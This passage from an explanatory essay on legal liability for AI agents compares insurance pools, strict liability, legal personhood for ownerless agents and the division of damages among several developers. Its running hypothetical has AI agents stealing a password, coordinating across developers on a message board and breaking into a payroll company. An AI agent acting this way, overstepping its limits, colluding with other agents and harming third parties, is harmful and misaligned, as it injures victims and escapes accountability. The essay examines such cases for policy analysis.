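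In the United States, that pool comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor site must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators of large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. The insurance also covers the operator's suppliers, and after the most serious accidents the operator can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, so victims don't have to find out whether a faulty part or an employee's mistake was to blame.

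Under a similar law for AI, the developer's own insurer would pay the payroll company, and other developers would contribute only after a much larger disaster. Insurance would also solve the problem of the developer with $4 million, if the premium reflected the risk. A fair premium for the test would be about $2 million without precautions, $800,000 with monitoring, and $200,000 with both monitoring and isolation. The developer would then choose both precautions, as a rich one does under strict liability. But this works only if the insurer can inspect the test. If it charges every developer the same premium, a developer can't lower its premium by taking precautions.

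When companies share the cost of disasters, each has a reason to check on the others. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. AI developers might do the same if each could owe large sums for a rival's mistake.

Reactors are far easier to insure than AI agents, though. The United States has fewer than 100 large reactors, all licensed, whereas anyone can download an open model and run an agent on it without telling an insurer. A flaw in a popular model could also cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day, and insurers do badly when their customers all claim at once. The cap on the industry's liability is also a kind of subsidy, because somebody else bears any losses above it.

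### Making the agent a legal person

Insurance and strict liability still need an owner or a developer who can be found. Leibo and colleagues propose a limited legal personhood for agents with no traceable owner or developer. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote. The agent would need a fixed identity, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic address. A court could then seize its money or "arrest" its software.

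Suppose the agent that entered the payroll company had no traceable owner but had earned $3 million by selling code. If the agent were a legal person, the company could collect the $3 million by proving that the agent broke in. That would be far less than the company lost, but better than nothing.

This might not require legal personhood. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against cryptocurrency itself when they don't know who owns it, and lawmakers could let victims make similar claims. Arresting software is less of a threat than arresting a ship, because a ship is valuable and there is only one of it, while another copy of the agent may already be running elsewhere.

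It is also unclear why an agent that steals passwords would register. Weinstock, who prefers to talk about "incorporating" AI, offers a partial answer. He says that wolves domesticated themselves by waiting at the edge of the village and behaving well enough to be fed, and that untamed agents might similarly accept legal duties in return for access to banks and shops. This seems more likely to work on agents that try to trade than on those that try to break in.

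The main objection to AI personhood is that it would let developers shed their liability, which Truthdig calls "responsibility laundering". A developer could register its test agent as a person, give it $10,000 and leave the payroll company to sue the agent for $20 million. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar problem in Roman law. A master who let a slave do business with a set fund was generally liable only up to the value of the fund, unless he had ordered the deal himself. If developers had the same protection, they would face the least liability when their agents owned nothing.

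Leibo and colleagues can answer that they are mainly concerned with agents whose owners are dead or untraceable. Lawmakers could also keep any known developer fully liable. That would address the laundering of liability, but when the developer is known, personhood would then add only a second defendant with less money.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI often say that the law already recognises persons who aren't human. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan replies that those persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An ownerless AI agent has no such officeholder, so making it a legal person would leave out what made the earlier arrangements work. Gervais and Nay say that the law of several US states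 already allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

### Agents from several developers

The payroll case becomes harder if the agents come from three developers. Suppose the agents meet on a public message board. One posts the password, another writes a program that uses it, and a third breaks in. The attack would fail if any one of them were missing, and the loss is still $20 million.

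| Proposal | Who would pay | What the payroll company would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Objective standards | Each developer that was careless | Carelessness and its effect, separately for each developer |
| Five factors | Developers whose agents acted intentionally | The factors for each agent, and a reason to attribute its conduct to its developer |
| Dog law | Each owner, or a common fund if nobody can find one | Not settled |
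| Five layers | Each developer by its share, or any of them for the whole loss | Foreseeable harm, after which developers would have to show they were careful |
| Strict liability | Each developer whose agent helped cause the loss | That each agent took part |
| Nuclear-style pool | The developers' insurers, then the whole industry | That insured agents caused the loss |
| Personhood | The agents | That each agent took part, and that it has money |

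Ayres and Balkin divide duties among companies that build, adjust and sell a single system, but the three developers in this case aren't part of one supply chain and may never have heard of one another. The developer whose agent only posted a password could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what strangers' agents would do with it, though each published case of agents passing messages weakens that argument.

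Hilbert deals with this better, because he would keep the rule that when several parties cause a harm that can't be divided among them, the victim may collect the full amount from any of them. If the fair shares were $10 million, $6 million and $4 million and the first developer was bankrupt, the other two would have to cover its $10 million. He also points to the American Superfund law on toxic waste, under which a polluter that wants to pay less has to prove that its share was smaller. This protects the victim, but a developer whose agent posted one password could have to pay the full $20 million.

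To divide liability fairly, a court would need to know what each agent passed to the others. Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing this as a graph of people, companies and AI systems, with links showing who influenced whom. That would require matching records from all three developers, and the graph would be incomplete if an agent had no known owner.

A pool could pay claims first, and the developers could dispute their shares afterwards. The US vaccine injury fund, financed by a tax on each dose, is a precedent. Hilbert notes that about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury.

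Splitting damages among developers also weakens each one's reason to be careful. In the earlier example, isolating the test cost $500,000 and prevented $600,000 of expected losses. If one of three developers could prevent the same joint loss at the same cost, but expected to pay only a third of any damages, isolation would save it only $200,000, so it wouldn't isolate the test. The other two would have the same incentive. An insurer or pool that covered all three would save the full $600,000, so it would have a reason to require isolation for cover.
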